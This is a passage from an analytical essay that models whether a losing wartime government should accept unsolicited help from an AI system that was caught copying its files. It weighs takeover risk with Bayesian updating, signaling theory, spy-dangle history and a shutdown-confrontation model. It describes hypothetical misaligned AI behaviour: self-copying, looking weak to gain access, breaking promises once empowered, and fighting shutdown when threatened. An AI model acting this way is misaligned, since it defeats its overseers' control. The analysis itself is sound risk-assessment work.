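These errors can push the minister in either direction. An identifiable enemy with a record of atrocities is easier to picture than an AI risk described in a paragraph about network permissions. In *Making the Best of the Most Important Century* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described two ways of thinking about powerful AI. In the "competition" frame, who gets it first matters most, so one should help the right side win. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that haste leads to a bad outcome for everybody, so one should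 slow down and cooperate.

Karnofsky thought both frames had merit, but he worried that people would overrate competition by default. Beating the bad guys stirs people more than avoiding a disaster with an impersonal cause such as sloppy design. Focusing on competition also lets them do what they were already inclined to do, which is to strengthen their own side. The government of a losing army is an extreme case, because it has thought about nothing but the competition for eight months.

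But there is little evidence that one fear drives out another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more throughout. Reading headlines at home is very different from being shelled, and both concerns in the study were about AI. The minister can at least raise the AI risk in cabinet without fearing that his colleagues will become less concerned about the enemy.

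The opposite error occurs when images of human extinction make any probability seem too high. Suppose the engineers explain the mysterious files and lower p to 0.003. With the other starting values, accepting is then worth 0.98 and refusing 0.82. A minister who still refuses because "it could kill us all" seems to be ignoring how low p is.

He may have a good reason to refuse, though. If he counts the losses of everyone in the world, L could be about 0.0005, as in the earlier table, which makes the break-even p only 0.0013. A p of 0.003 is more than twice that, so refusing would be right. Unlike someone reacting only to an image, he can name a probability at which he would accept the help.

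### Halving and doubling p

The cabinet can check for both errors by asking whether the decision would change if p were half as large or twice as large.

| p | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.907 | 0.795 | Accept |
| 0.3 | 0.833 | 0.771 | Accept |
| 0.6 | 0.686 | 0.722 | Refuse |

Here halving p would still favour accepting the AI's help, but doubling it would favour refusing. Nobody could claim to know p to within a factor of two, so the minister has reason to have the engineers look for evidence that could raise it above 0.49, and to ignore work that could only lower it. (A later section covers how to choose when the evidence leaves a range for p.) If p had started at 0.1, both 0.05 and 0.2 would favour accepting, and the cabinet could stop debating the AI's aims and return to dR.

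Each minister should write down his choice for each of the three values before seeing the table. A minister who makes the same choice each time may have a sound reason, such as an L above 0.45 or a very low kA, and the others should ask him what it is. If he can only describe the enemy's prisons or the end of the world, he has not yet used the estimate of p.

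## What an unsolicited offer says about the AI's aims

The engineers based their 0.3 on the copied files and a guess about systems of this kind. They left out the system's most conspicuous act, which was sending the minister an unsolicited plan that might win the war and would give the system access to the army's networks.

Suppose a misaligned system in this position would make such an offer with probability 0.6, and a sound one with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 systems with the same record, 300 are misaligned, and 180 of those make the offer. Of the 700 sound ones, 140 do. The minister is dealing with one of these 320 systems, so p is now 180/320, or about 0.56. In general, if m is the chance that a misaligned system would make the offer and n the chance that a sound one would, Bayes' rule gives:

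p after the offer = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·n)

This raises p above the break-even value of 0.49. Refusing is now worth 0.728 and accepting 0.704, so the minister should refuse. If he had asked for a plan himself, both kinds of system would presumably have produced one, so p would have stayed at 0.3 and he should have accepted. If misaligned systems are more likely to raise the subject, the same plan against the same enemy can be worth accepting when the minister asks for it but not when the AI volunteers it.

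If the AI had made no offer, that would have been evidence too. On the same numbers, 120 misaligned systems and 560 sound ones make no offer, so silence would have lowered p to 0.18. A minister who would not have found silence reassuring must think that m and n are about equal, so the offer gives him no reason for alarm.

### How readily each kind of system would offer

Both numbers are debatable. A loyal system that sees the shells running out might think it wrong to withhold a winning plan, which would put n well above 0.2. But its job is planning convoys and guarding networks, and a system trained not to seek power might hesitate to offer to command an air campaign.

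A misaligned system has a reason to offer help, because asking for access is safer than stealing it. But the engineers caught this system copying files two months ago, and an offer gives them a reason to examine it more closely. A patient misaligned system might instead plan its convoys faultlessly and wait for a desperate general to ask for help.

| Chance that a misaligned system offers (m) | Chance that a sound system offers (n) | p after the offer | Better option |
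|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | Accept |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | Accept |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | Accept |

With a prior of 0.3, the offer changes the decision if a misaligned system is more than about 2.25 times as likely to make it as a sound one. If both are equally likely to make it, the offer is not evidence about the system's aims. This could happen if the developer had trained all its systems to volunteer whatever might help, or if someone had already asked the system whether it could do anything else. The engineers can ask the developer about the training and check the logs for such a request.

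Two complications make the offer look worse. First, the values of m and n have to describe systems that have already copied files, and a misaligned system that was copying itself may be more likely than most to ask for access. Second, a misaligned system is unlikely to ask unless it expects to gain from it, so the offer is evidence about kA as well as p. If this raises kA from 0.5 to 0.6, the break-even p falls from 0.49 to 0.38.

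### Signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how people's actions can reveal things about them that their words can't. In his example, some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by going to school, so he takes the 1 instead. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he goes. Employers can then infer ability from schooling, even if the schooling taught nothing. If they required less than 1 unit, everybody would go and employers still couldn't tell the workers apart.

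An offer distinguishes loyal systems from misaligned ones only if the misaligned ones would lose more by making it, and the extra loss outweighs what they would gain from access. Either kind loses almost nothing by writing to the minister.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied costless messages, or *cheap talk*, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their standard example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants to act on exactly that number, but the adviser wants him to act on a slightly higher one. If the gap is 0.1, the adviser can credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the gap is 0.25 or more, his messages convey nothing.

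Cheap talk can therefore work between parties who want nearly the same thing. But a loyal system and a misaligned one both want the minister to grant access, the loyal one to win the war and the misaligned one to keep the access afterwards. Either will write whatever persuades him, so he should not change p because the system professes devotion to the country.

A misaligned system that can do the minister's arithmetic may adjust its behaviour. If he refuses whenever m is 0.6, the offer gains it nothing. But if misaligned systems hold back often enough to bring m just below 0.45, with n still at 0.2, p falls just under the break-even value and he accepts. The minister should therefore be wary of any m he has estimated from systems that did not expect him to estimate it.

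### What to look for in the offer

The details of the plan may carry more information than the fact that it arrived.

The timing of an offer is hard to interpret in a losing war. The army needs help most in the same weeks that the minister has no time to check it, so a loyal system and a misaligned one would make their offers at the same time. The logs might still help tell the two apart. If they show that the system had mapped the enemy's fuel pumps five months ago, when the engineers had time to test the plan, it should have to explain why it waited.

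The access it demands is easier to judge, because the engineers can ask whether the attack needs both entry to the networks and an end to officers' approval. Perhaps officers could approve the whole list of targets the evening before without slowing the attack. Suppose 30% of misaligned systems making this offer would include a needless demand like that, and 10% of sound ones would do so out of carelessness. Finding such a demand raises p from 0.56 to 0.79. If the attack does need both, the demand isn't evidence either way, because a sound system would make it too.

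It also matters whether people can inspect the help and undo it. A misaligned system gains very little by giving officers a list of weak points in the enemy's radios, with evidence they can check and then use themselves, or by accepting access through a single cable that a guard can pull out. Such terms would slow a loyal system somewhat but deny a misaligned one most of what it wanted. An offer that included them would be the closest thing the minister has to the signal that schooling provides in Spence's model, but the plan he received doesn't propose any.

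Finally, he would like to know whether the enemy got the same offer, though he is unlikely to find out in six weeks. If this same system also made the offer to the enemy, loyalty to his government could not explain it. A separate copy of the model on the enemy's own servers, however, might be loyal to the enemy. A later section covers what happens when an AI can take its offer elsewhere.

### A counter-offer

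The minister can propose better terms rather than wait for them. He can reply that the system may help if it gives the engineers its plan and tools to inspect and lets officers approve each step.

Suppose a sound system would accept these terms with probability 0.9 and a misaligned one with probability 0.4. Starting from p = 0.56, the system accepts with probability 0.62, and p falls to about 0.36. If it refuses, p rises to about 0.89. A refusal raises p so much because sound systems rarely refuse. But a sound system might refuse if it honestly believed that the slower attack would fail and get soldiers killed, so the minister should at least ask for its reasons and have officers check them.

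With p at 0.36, full access, which the system first asked for, is again better than no help, 0.802 against 0.760. But the minister can also hold the system to the terms it has just accepted. The earlier estimates for partial help under officers' approval were 0.25 for kA and 0.3 for dA. With those numbers, limited help is worth 0.855, more than either alternative.

The case for full access gets weaker if misaligned systems accept the limited terms in order to earn that access. The last three columns of this table show the value of each option after the system has accepted the limited terms.

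| Chance that a misaligned system accepts | p if it accepts | p if it refuses | Full access | No help | Limited help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.802 | 0.760 | 0.855 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.735 | 0.738 | 0.823 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.704 | 0.728 | 0.808 |

In the bottom row, both kinds of system accept equally often, so the answer doesn't help the minister tell which kind he has. If he treats acceptance as a pass and grants full access, he is worse off than if he had refused all help at the start. The test stops justifying full access well before the two rates are equal, once misaligned systems accept more than about 67% of the time.

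Limited help is still the best option in every row, because its advantage comes from the restrictions, not from learning anything. Even at p = 0.56, it beats refusing as long as its kA stays below about 0.40. That kA is therefore the number to worry about. Requiring officers' approval restricts the AI very little if they don't understand the steps they approve.

### Volunteers and planted agents

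Spy services have long dealt with strangers who offer decisive help but can't prove their loyalty. A volunteer may be genuine, or he may be a *dangle*, someone the other side sends to pass on false information and learn how the service works.

In August 1960 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, stopped two American students on a Moscow bridge and asked them to take two envelopes to the US embassy. The envelopes contained information on the downing of an American U-2 spy plane, the names of Soviet intelligence trainees, and a photograph of Penkovsky with an American officer, according to Burkett (2022) in *Review Essay The Courier*. He also approached British and Canadian businessmen. He did not meet CIA and British officers until eight months later, in London. His material on Soviet missiles later helped American analysts identify the ones in Cuba.

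Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed radar for Soviet military aircraft, had to wait longer. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes how he approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977 and got no reply, because headquarters feared that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had sent him as bait. In December he gave the CIA two pages on aircraft electronics. Headquarters found them highly interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, which seems to have been its condition for risking a meeting. In February 1978 Tolkachev wrote that he was in a "vicious circle", because he was afraid to identify himself on paper and the CIA was afraid to meet him unless he did.

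The Pentagon happened to have just told the CIA how much it wanted exactly this kind of material. After his sixth approach, headquarters agreed to telephone him, and a CIA officer first met him on New Year's Day 1979. Military officials later said his data had saved them up to five years of research.

The "grave damage" standard follows Spence's logic. The KGB could let a planted agent hand over interesting papers but was very reluctant to let him hand over ruinous ones. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, quotes Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, as saying that nobody in the Soviet military would approve the release of even worthless documents, for fear of later being shot for treason. But the standard nearly excluded a genuine volunteer who did not dare to send his best material to people who might mishandle it.

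A similar rule of thumb then failed completely. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, reviewed volunteers whom the agency's counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, had condemned as plants, and concluded that most had probably been genuine. He also noticed that the KGB had not used one of its own staff officers as a dangle in any of these cases, presumably because a staff officer who really defected would do so much harm. Over the years his colleagues came to assume that the KGB never would.

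In May 1987 a KGB staff officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, slipped documents to the CIA's Moscow chief on a night train. The CIA badly wanted to know how it had lost so many Soviet agents in the previous two years. Ames had sold their names, but Zhomov falsely blamed brilliant KGB surveillance and clumsy American methods. To build his credibility, he first warned of a coming wave of dangles, which the KGB then sent. Orleans thinks Ames had probably told Moscow that the CIA assumed the KGB wouldn't use staff officers as dangles. Once the KGB knew about this test, it could decide that passing it was worth the risk, and passing then made Zhomov more convincing.

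The warning signs resemble those in the minister's case. Zhomov turned up just when the CIA most needed someone like him, and he dictated how they would communicate, so nobody could question him at length. When the CIA asked him hard questions, he said he was saving his best information until he was safely in America, yet he never asked when that would be. Some managers resisted pressing him in case it would "make him mad". By 1990 the five people following the case at headquarters were taking straw polls on whether he was genuine, and a majority said yes only about half the time.

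The CIA settled the matter by offering him what he claimed to want. In July 1990 it prepared a passport and a route out through Estonia to Finland, but he never arrived. A genuine defector would have valued the escape highly, but an agent under KGB control could not take it, so the two could hardly have behaved alike. The minister's counter-offer is a weaker test, because a misaligned system can accept it and wait. The minister would need terms that would defeat a misaligned system's aims if it accepted them even for a while. Giving up every copy of itself would be one such term, but the engineers could never be sure they had found all the copies.

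False suspicion did damage too. Partly because of Zhomov's reports, the CIA discarded information from a genuine Russian volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko.

Zhomov was one of many false agents who fooled the CIA. Coffey (2012), in a review of *Castro's Secrets*, reports that Cuba found and turned more than four dozen of the CIA's Cuban agents, and that the CIA learned of this only when a Cuban officer defected in 1987. Benjamin Fischer, the agency's former chief historian, counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. Many of these people were not volunteers, so the figure isn't a base rate for offers, but it does show that a service can fail for years to notice that its sources are working for the other side. The engineers have even less evidence to use, since no defector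 is likely to tell them what their system wants.

Whoever briefs the cabinet also needs to identify the system's own forecast of the attack's success as such, because ministers can't discount it for its source if it reaches them under the general staff's letterhead. In his 1995 *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, CIA director John Deutch disclosed that the agency had passed on sensitive reports without telling readers that the sources were known or suspected to be under KGB control. The Spokesman-Review reported that he had identified 35 reports that lacked a proper warning about Soviet double agents.

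Gerber and his deputy suspected Zhomov from the start but decided to use him anyway. If he was genuine, his information would be valuable, and if not, his lies would show what the KGB wanted them to believe. They could take that risk because a false spy could mislead the CIA but couldn't take it over. The same reasoning supports accepting limited help from the minister's system, whose requests might reveal its aims, but it doesn't support giving the system full access.

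### Can the minister rely on the AI's promises?

Suppose the system promises to give up its access on the day the enemy surrenders. The simplest objection is that it could make this promise without meaning to keep it. Even if it is sincere at the time, it may later break the promise.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to conflicts between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so in principle both always prefer some settlement to fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep to the settlement. A side that is growing stronger is hard to trust because it will later be able to demand better terms. Goldstein expects AI systems to have this problem because their capabilities keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps.

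He also describes bargains whose terms shift power. A side that gains a strategic hill in a peace deal becomes stronger, so it has less reason to honour the rest of the deal. An agreement about whether people may switch an AI off has the same problem. The minister's bargain does too, because in exchange for the AI's promise he would give it the access that lets it break that promise safely.

Suppose, for example, that a misaligned system values a takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and keeping its word and collecting some reward at R. Before it has access, an attempt would succeed with probability 0.2 (kR), so it does better by keeping its word if R is above 0.2. After the minister accepts, an attempt would succeed with probability 0.5 (kA), so R must exceed 0.5. A system promised a reward it values at 0.3 could therefore agree sincerely and still have good reason to break its word once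 it has access.

Bluffing adds to the problem. Goldstein points out that each side in a conflict has an incentive to misrepresent its chances, and that this may have an unusually large effect here because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Countries often bluff by looking strong, but an AI that wants access would do better to look weak, so that the minister underestimates kA.

Some AI safety researchers nevertheless think bargaining with misaligned systems could work. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying an AI that secretly pursues its own aims if it helps make later, more dangerous systems safe. The AI might demonstrate its own misalignment, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools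 could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This would give the AI a stake in a future that people control.

Redwood Research sees human credibility as the main obstacle. An AI can't sue over a broken contract, and it may suspect that the deal is a trick to make it confess. Until it trusts the other side, it has reason to reveal nothing. Developers could improve their credibility by keeping small promises now, setting up the foundation in advance and not lying to AI systems about such offers. They could also offer more to make up for the doubt, although too high an offer would itself be hard to believe.

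This proposal suits the minister's case badly. It is meant for systems with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and his system, if misaligned, has a 20% chance of takeover even if he refuses its help. His government is also unlikely to be able to pay, since the general staff estimates that it will probably have lost the war before any payment is due. If the system thinks it has only a 60% chance of being paid, the reward needed to keep it honest after the government fully accepts its help rises from 0.5 to 0.83 of what a takeover would bring. The prospect of payment does give the system a reason to help the government win, but nobody doubted that it had one.

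He might do better to bargain for information his engineers can check, such as the location of every file the system copied. He could also offer it computing time and a guarantee against deletion if it admits to being misaligned. If a fifth of misaligned systems and no sound ones would confess on those terms, silence would lower p only from 0.56 to 0.51, still above the break-even value. A confession wouldn't be conclusive either, because some systems might ask for a deal when they have nothing to trade, as Redwood Research notes.

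An AI has less reason to break a promise when it would gain less by doing so. Under the limited terms of the counter-offer, a misaligned system's takeover attempt would succeed with probability 0.25, so the reward worth 0.3 would still deter it, provided the system was sure it would receive the reward.

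## Whether refusing the help lowers the risk

After the unsolicited offer, p was 0.56, and refusing was worth 0.728 compared with 0.704 for accepting. This small advantage depends on kR, the chance that a misaligned system takes over even though the minister refuses its help. So far we have assumed that kR is 0.2 without giving a reason.

As the comparison with race models showed, the AI's danger is a reason to refuse its help only to the extent that refusing would reduce that danger. Suppose one system, if misaligned, would take over with probability 0.3 after the minister accepted its help and could do nothing after he refused. At p = 0.56 he should narrowly refuse (0.820 against 0.815). A second system, if misaligned, would take over with probability 0.9 whether he accepted or refused. It is far more dangerous, but he should accept its help (0.484 against 0.405) because refusing would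 not make a takeover less likely.

Setting the values of accepting and refusing equal and solving for kR gives

Break-even kR = (kA·a) / r − (a − r) / (p·r)

where a and r are again the values of the war with and without the AI's help, 0.98 and 0.82. Refusing is better only while kR is below this number.

| p | Break-even kR |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None: accepting is better even at kR = 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 |
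| 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

At p = 0.56, the minister's margin is only 0.05. If he thinks a misaligned system would take over with probability above 0.40 without his help, he should accept the AI's help even if he is certain the AI offering it is misaligned.

### How a refused AI could still take over

Even if the minister refuses the help, the enemy or a third government might accept it. The system might also gain power through its ordinary work of planning convoys and guarding networks, which will keep requiring a few more permissions. It might break out by itself, which is harder to dismiss now that GPT-6.2 Astra has beaten AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. Or a later system might inherit its aims, perhaps because engineers used this one to help train it, and offer help to a minister who is more willing to accept.

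| Route to takeover after refusal | Illustrative chance, if the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|
| Someone else accepts | 0.05 |
| Ordinary use | 0.05 |
| The system acts alone | 0.07 |
| A successor with the same aims | 0.05 |

If the routes are independent, all four fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.95, or about 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for kR. The first row assumes a 10% chance that someone else accepts, followed by the 50% chance of takeover that the minister would face himself. If he raises the 10% to about 21%, kR reaches its break-even value. At 50%, kR is 0.37 and refusing is worth only 0.649. (The more factions there are that could accept, the higher this chance, as a later section explains.)

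Some of these routes stay open after acceptance too, so their risk belongs in both kR and kA. Suppose an adviser warns that a successor with the same aims would take over with an additional probability of 0.2, whatever the minister decides. Counting this risk on both sides raises kR to 0.36 and kA to 0.6. Refusing is then still slightly better, with a value of 0.654 against 0.649 for accepting. If the minister makes the easy mistake of counting it in kR alone, the value of accepting stays at 0.704 and accepting looks clearly better.

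### What refusal can achieve

Refusal lowers the risk most directly by denying the system access to the army's networks and keeping officers in charge of each step. These two effects account for most of the gap between kA and kR in the worked example.

Refusing may also give the engineers time to test the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that tests of an AI's aims and abilities are of little use unless somebody can hold the system back when the results are bad. Accepting the AI's help removes that ability. But the extra time is useful only if the government survives. If the enemy captures the data centre in two months, it will control the system and decide whether to accept its help.

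A recent delay at Anthropic shows how a company might use such time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and said it would extend the delay if progress on security was too slow. Smaller research projects continued.

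Refusal can also set a precedent. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development in September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed one within nine hours. In November, OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing a limit on how much smarter than people an AI may become. But *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after the first call there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei wrote that only law could make everyone comply.

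So one company's example can quickly change what its rivals say, though not necessarily what they do. The minister's refusal might have less influence. It may be a military secret, and if his country then loses the war, other governments may conclude that he should have accepted the help.

### "It will happen anyway"

Someone in the cabinet will say that refusing is pointless because the AI, or one like it, will get its power sooner or later. Written out, the argument runs:

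1. If the government refuses, the AI will have the same chance of takeover by some other route.
2. So refusing does not lower the risk of takeover.
3. Accepting makes defeat by the enemy much less likely.
4. If two options carry the same risk of the worst outcome, the government should choose the one with the lower risk of the next worst.
5. So the government should accept.

The steps are sound, and in the minister's position the third and fourth premises are hard to dispute. The conclusion depends on the first premise, that kR equals kA. A minister who accepts "it will happen anyway" without examining any of the routes raises kR from 0.2 to 0.5, which lowers the value of refusing from 0.728 to 0.589.

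However, the argument does not require takeover to be inevitable. At p = 0.56, its conclusion follows if kR exceeds 0.25, which is half of kA. Anyone who wants the minister to refuse therefore has to argue that refusing would cut the risk by more than half.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The paper, cited here in its authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover thinks consequences decide whether an act is right, so he can't dismiss this as a mere excuse. If taking the job really changes nothing, its consequences give no reason against it.

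Glover distinguishes making no difference from making a difference too small to notice. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm done to each villager, which adds up to a whole lunch.

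An AI takeover is somewhat like an election, in which a single vote affects who wins only if it decides the result. The AI either gains irreversible power or doesn't, and nobody knows how much access would be enough. Each permission an official grants for routine work therefore has some chance of being the decisive one, so "one more can't matter" is a bad argument for granting it.

Glover also rejects the popular reply "what if everyone did that?" A state that asked this about disarmament and ignored how other states would behave might disarm alone and be destroyed. The minister likewise can't justify refusing by pointing out how safe the world would be if every government refused.

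Glover's better answer is to look for side effects. A scientist who turns the job down on principle may make such work slightly less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when each person who abandons a currency gives the next a reason to follow. Glover calls these spirals and admits that nobody can predict where one will start. He also grants that side effects sometimes favour taking the job, as with an obscure scientist who has a large family and no other prospects. That scientist influences hardly anyone, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might matter a great deal. A government has more influence than an obscure scientist, but only if other governments learn what it did.

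Fairness might be another reason to refuse. Glover accepts that a man who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others, who must push harder, but he thinks a person who doesn't vote burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, replies that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. The minister's case is like the car example, because accepting the help would make it harder for other governments to keep refusing.

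The minister might instead say that even if takeover is coming, he won't be the one who brings it about. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies might rule the world, but not through him. He objects that a person who follows it can keep his own hands clean while other people suffer for it. If kR really equalled kA, the minister's refusal would mean that his citizens lost the war, and it would protect none of them. Glover adds that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance had good effects in Russia that nobody could have calculated, so a consequentialist could have defended it too.

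### When the rival seems certain to go ahead

The same argument is common in debates about racing to build AGI (AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let one country dominate the rest, that national security depends on which country gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will. The table gives one country's payoffs, first as the supporters see them and then after two corrections.

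| Country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the corrections | 3 | 1 |

Supporters of racing to AGI hold that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to the outcome where both race, because haste makes AI takeover, misuse of AGI and nuclear war more likely. They also assign a lower value to racing alone, because a small lead may not bring domination, and a lagging rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

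They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and argue instead that this case is unrealistic. In their view, no country is bound to race, and one that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, because racing convinces the rival that it must race too. A country can also use agreements and deterrence to discourage its rival from racing. They add that there was not yet a real race in 2025, since governments were investing little in the most advanced models, and that believing in a race could start one.

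Their case depends more on this influence than the headline conclusion suggests. In the corrected table, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country that could not affect its rival would therefore never lose by racing. If the rival is sure to answer racing with racing, holding back is better only if it lowers the rival's chance of racing below two thirds. (They ask readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, but the point about influence follows from the order alone. They also say that a catastrophe might be much worse than the table implies, which would favour holding back.)

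The minister has some of this influence too. His enemy expects to win nine times in ten without the AI. If help would raise that chance to 99%, the enemy should accept only if p is below about 0.06, assuming he shares the minister's values for L, kA and kR. "They will take it if we don't" is therefore a weak argument when the enemy is winning and has serious doubts about the system. It becomes much stronger if the minister accepts, because the enemy will then expect to lose and have his own reasons to take the risk.

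The best case for accepting is that a losing government controls little. It can't punish a third country that accepts, it can't verify anyone's promise, and after a defeat the enemy decides what happens to the servers. It can only hope to influence others, but it knows when its shells will run out. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) strengthens this case by arguing that misaligned AGI would make a takeover catastrophe likely, because power is useful for almost any goal. If that holds for an AI without any general's help, kR may be well above 0.40, in which case the minister should accept whatever p is. The paper also discusses the objection that an AI might often achieve its goal better by specialised means than by seeking power.

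This argument is strong against a minister who refuses and then does nothing. It is weaker if he can close some of the routes, for instance by cutting the system's network connections or having his engineers destroy the servers before the enemy arrives. He should estimate kR for the kind of refusal he would actually carry out.

### Could refusal provoke the AI?

Refusing might itself raise kR by giving the system a reason to act. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out when an AI that people may shut down would gain more by seizing control. In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 each period it runs. People shut it down with probability s per period, after which it earns nothing. It values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward now, so a γ near 1 means a patient AI.

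Obeying for good is worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − s)). If the AI seizes control at once, it gives up that period's reward and pays a cost C, but then collects its reward for ever with no risk of shutdown. This is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C. Confrontation therefore pays when

C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

With γ at 0.99 and s at 1%, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI should fight unless doing so would lose it about 49 periods' reward. With γ at 0.9 and s at 10%, the limit falls to 3.7 periods' reward. If fighting loses no reward and s is 1%, any AI with γ above about 0.91 should fight. A very impatient AI, with γ at 0.5, should not fight even if it would lose no reward by doing so, when it faces a 50% chance of shutdown in each period.

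Suppose the minister refuses the help and also talks of deleting the AI, which raises s from 1% to 5%. For the patient AI, the limit on C below which fighting is the better choice rises from 49 to 82. If C is 60, the AI does better to obey before the talk of deletion and to fight after it. This change comes from the prospect of shutdown, and the minister can refuse the help without raising that prospect. In the model, the AI never does better by fighting if s is zero.

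Saklakov assumes that a takeover attempt always succeeds, but a minister should not. Suppose instead that an attempt has a 20% chance of success, ends in shutdown if it fails, and reduces the AI's payoff by 1 either way. For the patient AI, an attempt is then worth 0.2 × 99 − 1 = 18.8. Obeying is worth 50.25 when s is 1% and 16.8 when s is 5%, so an attempt is worth more than obeying only when s exceeds about 4.4%. If the minister had accepted the help and given the system a 50% chance of success, an attempt would be worth 48.5, almost as much as obeying at s = 1%. Giving a system access can therefore increase its incentive to attempt a takeover about as much as threatening it can.

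The model can't be used to find a value for kR. Its periods have no defined length, so nobody could measure γ or s for a real system. It also keeps s fixed and includes no reason for the AI to wait for a better opportunity, though a refused system might well wait. Saklakov's claim that nearly all misaligned AI systems would resist shutdown rests on a theorem about goals drawn at random, which is not how training produces them. Saklakov also calls the model simplistic. Still, it gives the minister a reason to expect that threatening a patient AI with shutdown makes an attempt more attractive.

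Saklakov also concludes that people should shut an AI down first if it would lose nothing by fighting and both sides know it. In the model, a shutdown always works. The minister's system has copied files to another server, so a shutdown might miss a copy, which would then have nothing to gain by obeying. The minister's kR is only 0.05 from its break-even value, so he has reason to reject the plan without threatening deletion and to have the engineers look for copies before they switch anything off. Leaving the system in charge of the convoys in the meantime would give it less reason to act, but would keep open the route through ordinary use.

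## How to weigh a loss now against a danger later

Refusing is slightly better for the minister's country at p = 0.56. On a scale where takeover is a loss of 1, accepting the AI's help gives a loss of 0.296 and refusing gives 0.272. In both figures, a takeover in ten years counts as much as one next month. But the army will run out of shells in six weeks, while the AI might wait for years, so someone in the cabinet is bound to argue that the country should survive the winter first and deal with the AI afterwards.

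People may give a later danger less weight for at least four reasons. They may care less about what happens later (pure impatience), or they may give special weight to the present (present bias). The danger may be averted in the meantime. A leader may also expect to be gone by the time it arrives. All four lower the same weight in the calculation, so it is easy to pass off a bad reason as a good one.

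### What a discount does to the decision

A *discount factor*, D, is the weight of a later loss relative to an equal loss now. Defeat would come almost at once, so only the loss from takeover needs one:

Loss if accepting = p·kA·D + (1 − p·kA)·dA·L

Loss if refusing = p·kR·D + (1 − p·kR)·dR·L

Accepting carries more of the takeover risk, so a lower D helps it more. The two losses are equal when

Break-even D = L·[(1 − p·kR)·dR − (1 − p·kA)·dA] / [p·(kA − kR)]

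At p = 0.56 this comes to about 0.86, and below that the minister should accept.

*Exponential discounting*, the standard method in economics, reduces the weight of a loss by the same proportion for each year of delay, so a loss t years away gets the weight δ^t. At 5% a year, δ is 0.95, and a three-year delay lowers D to 0.857. A minister who would refuse the AI's help if the takeover were due tomorrow should therefore accept it if the takeover is three years away.

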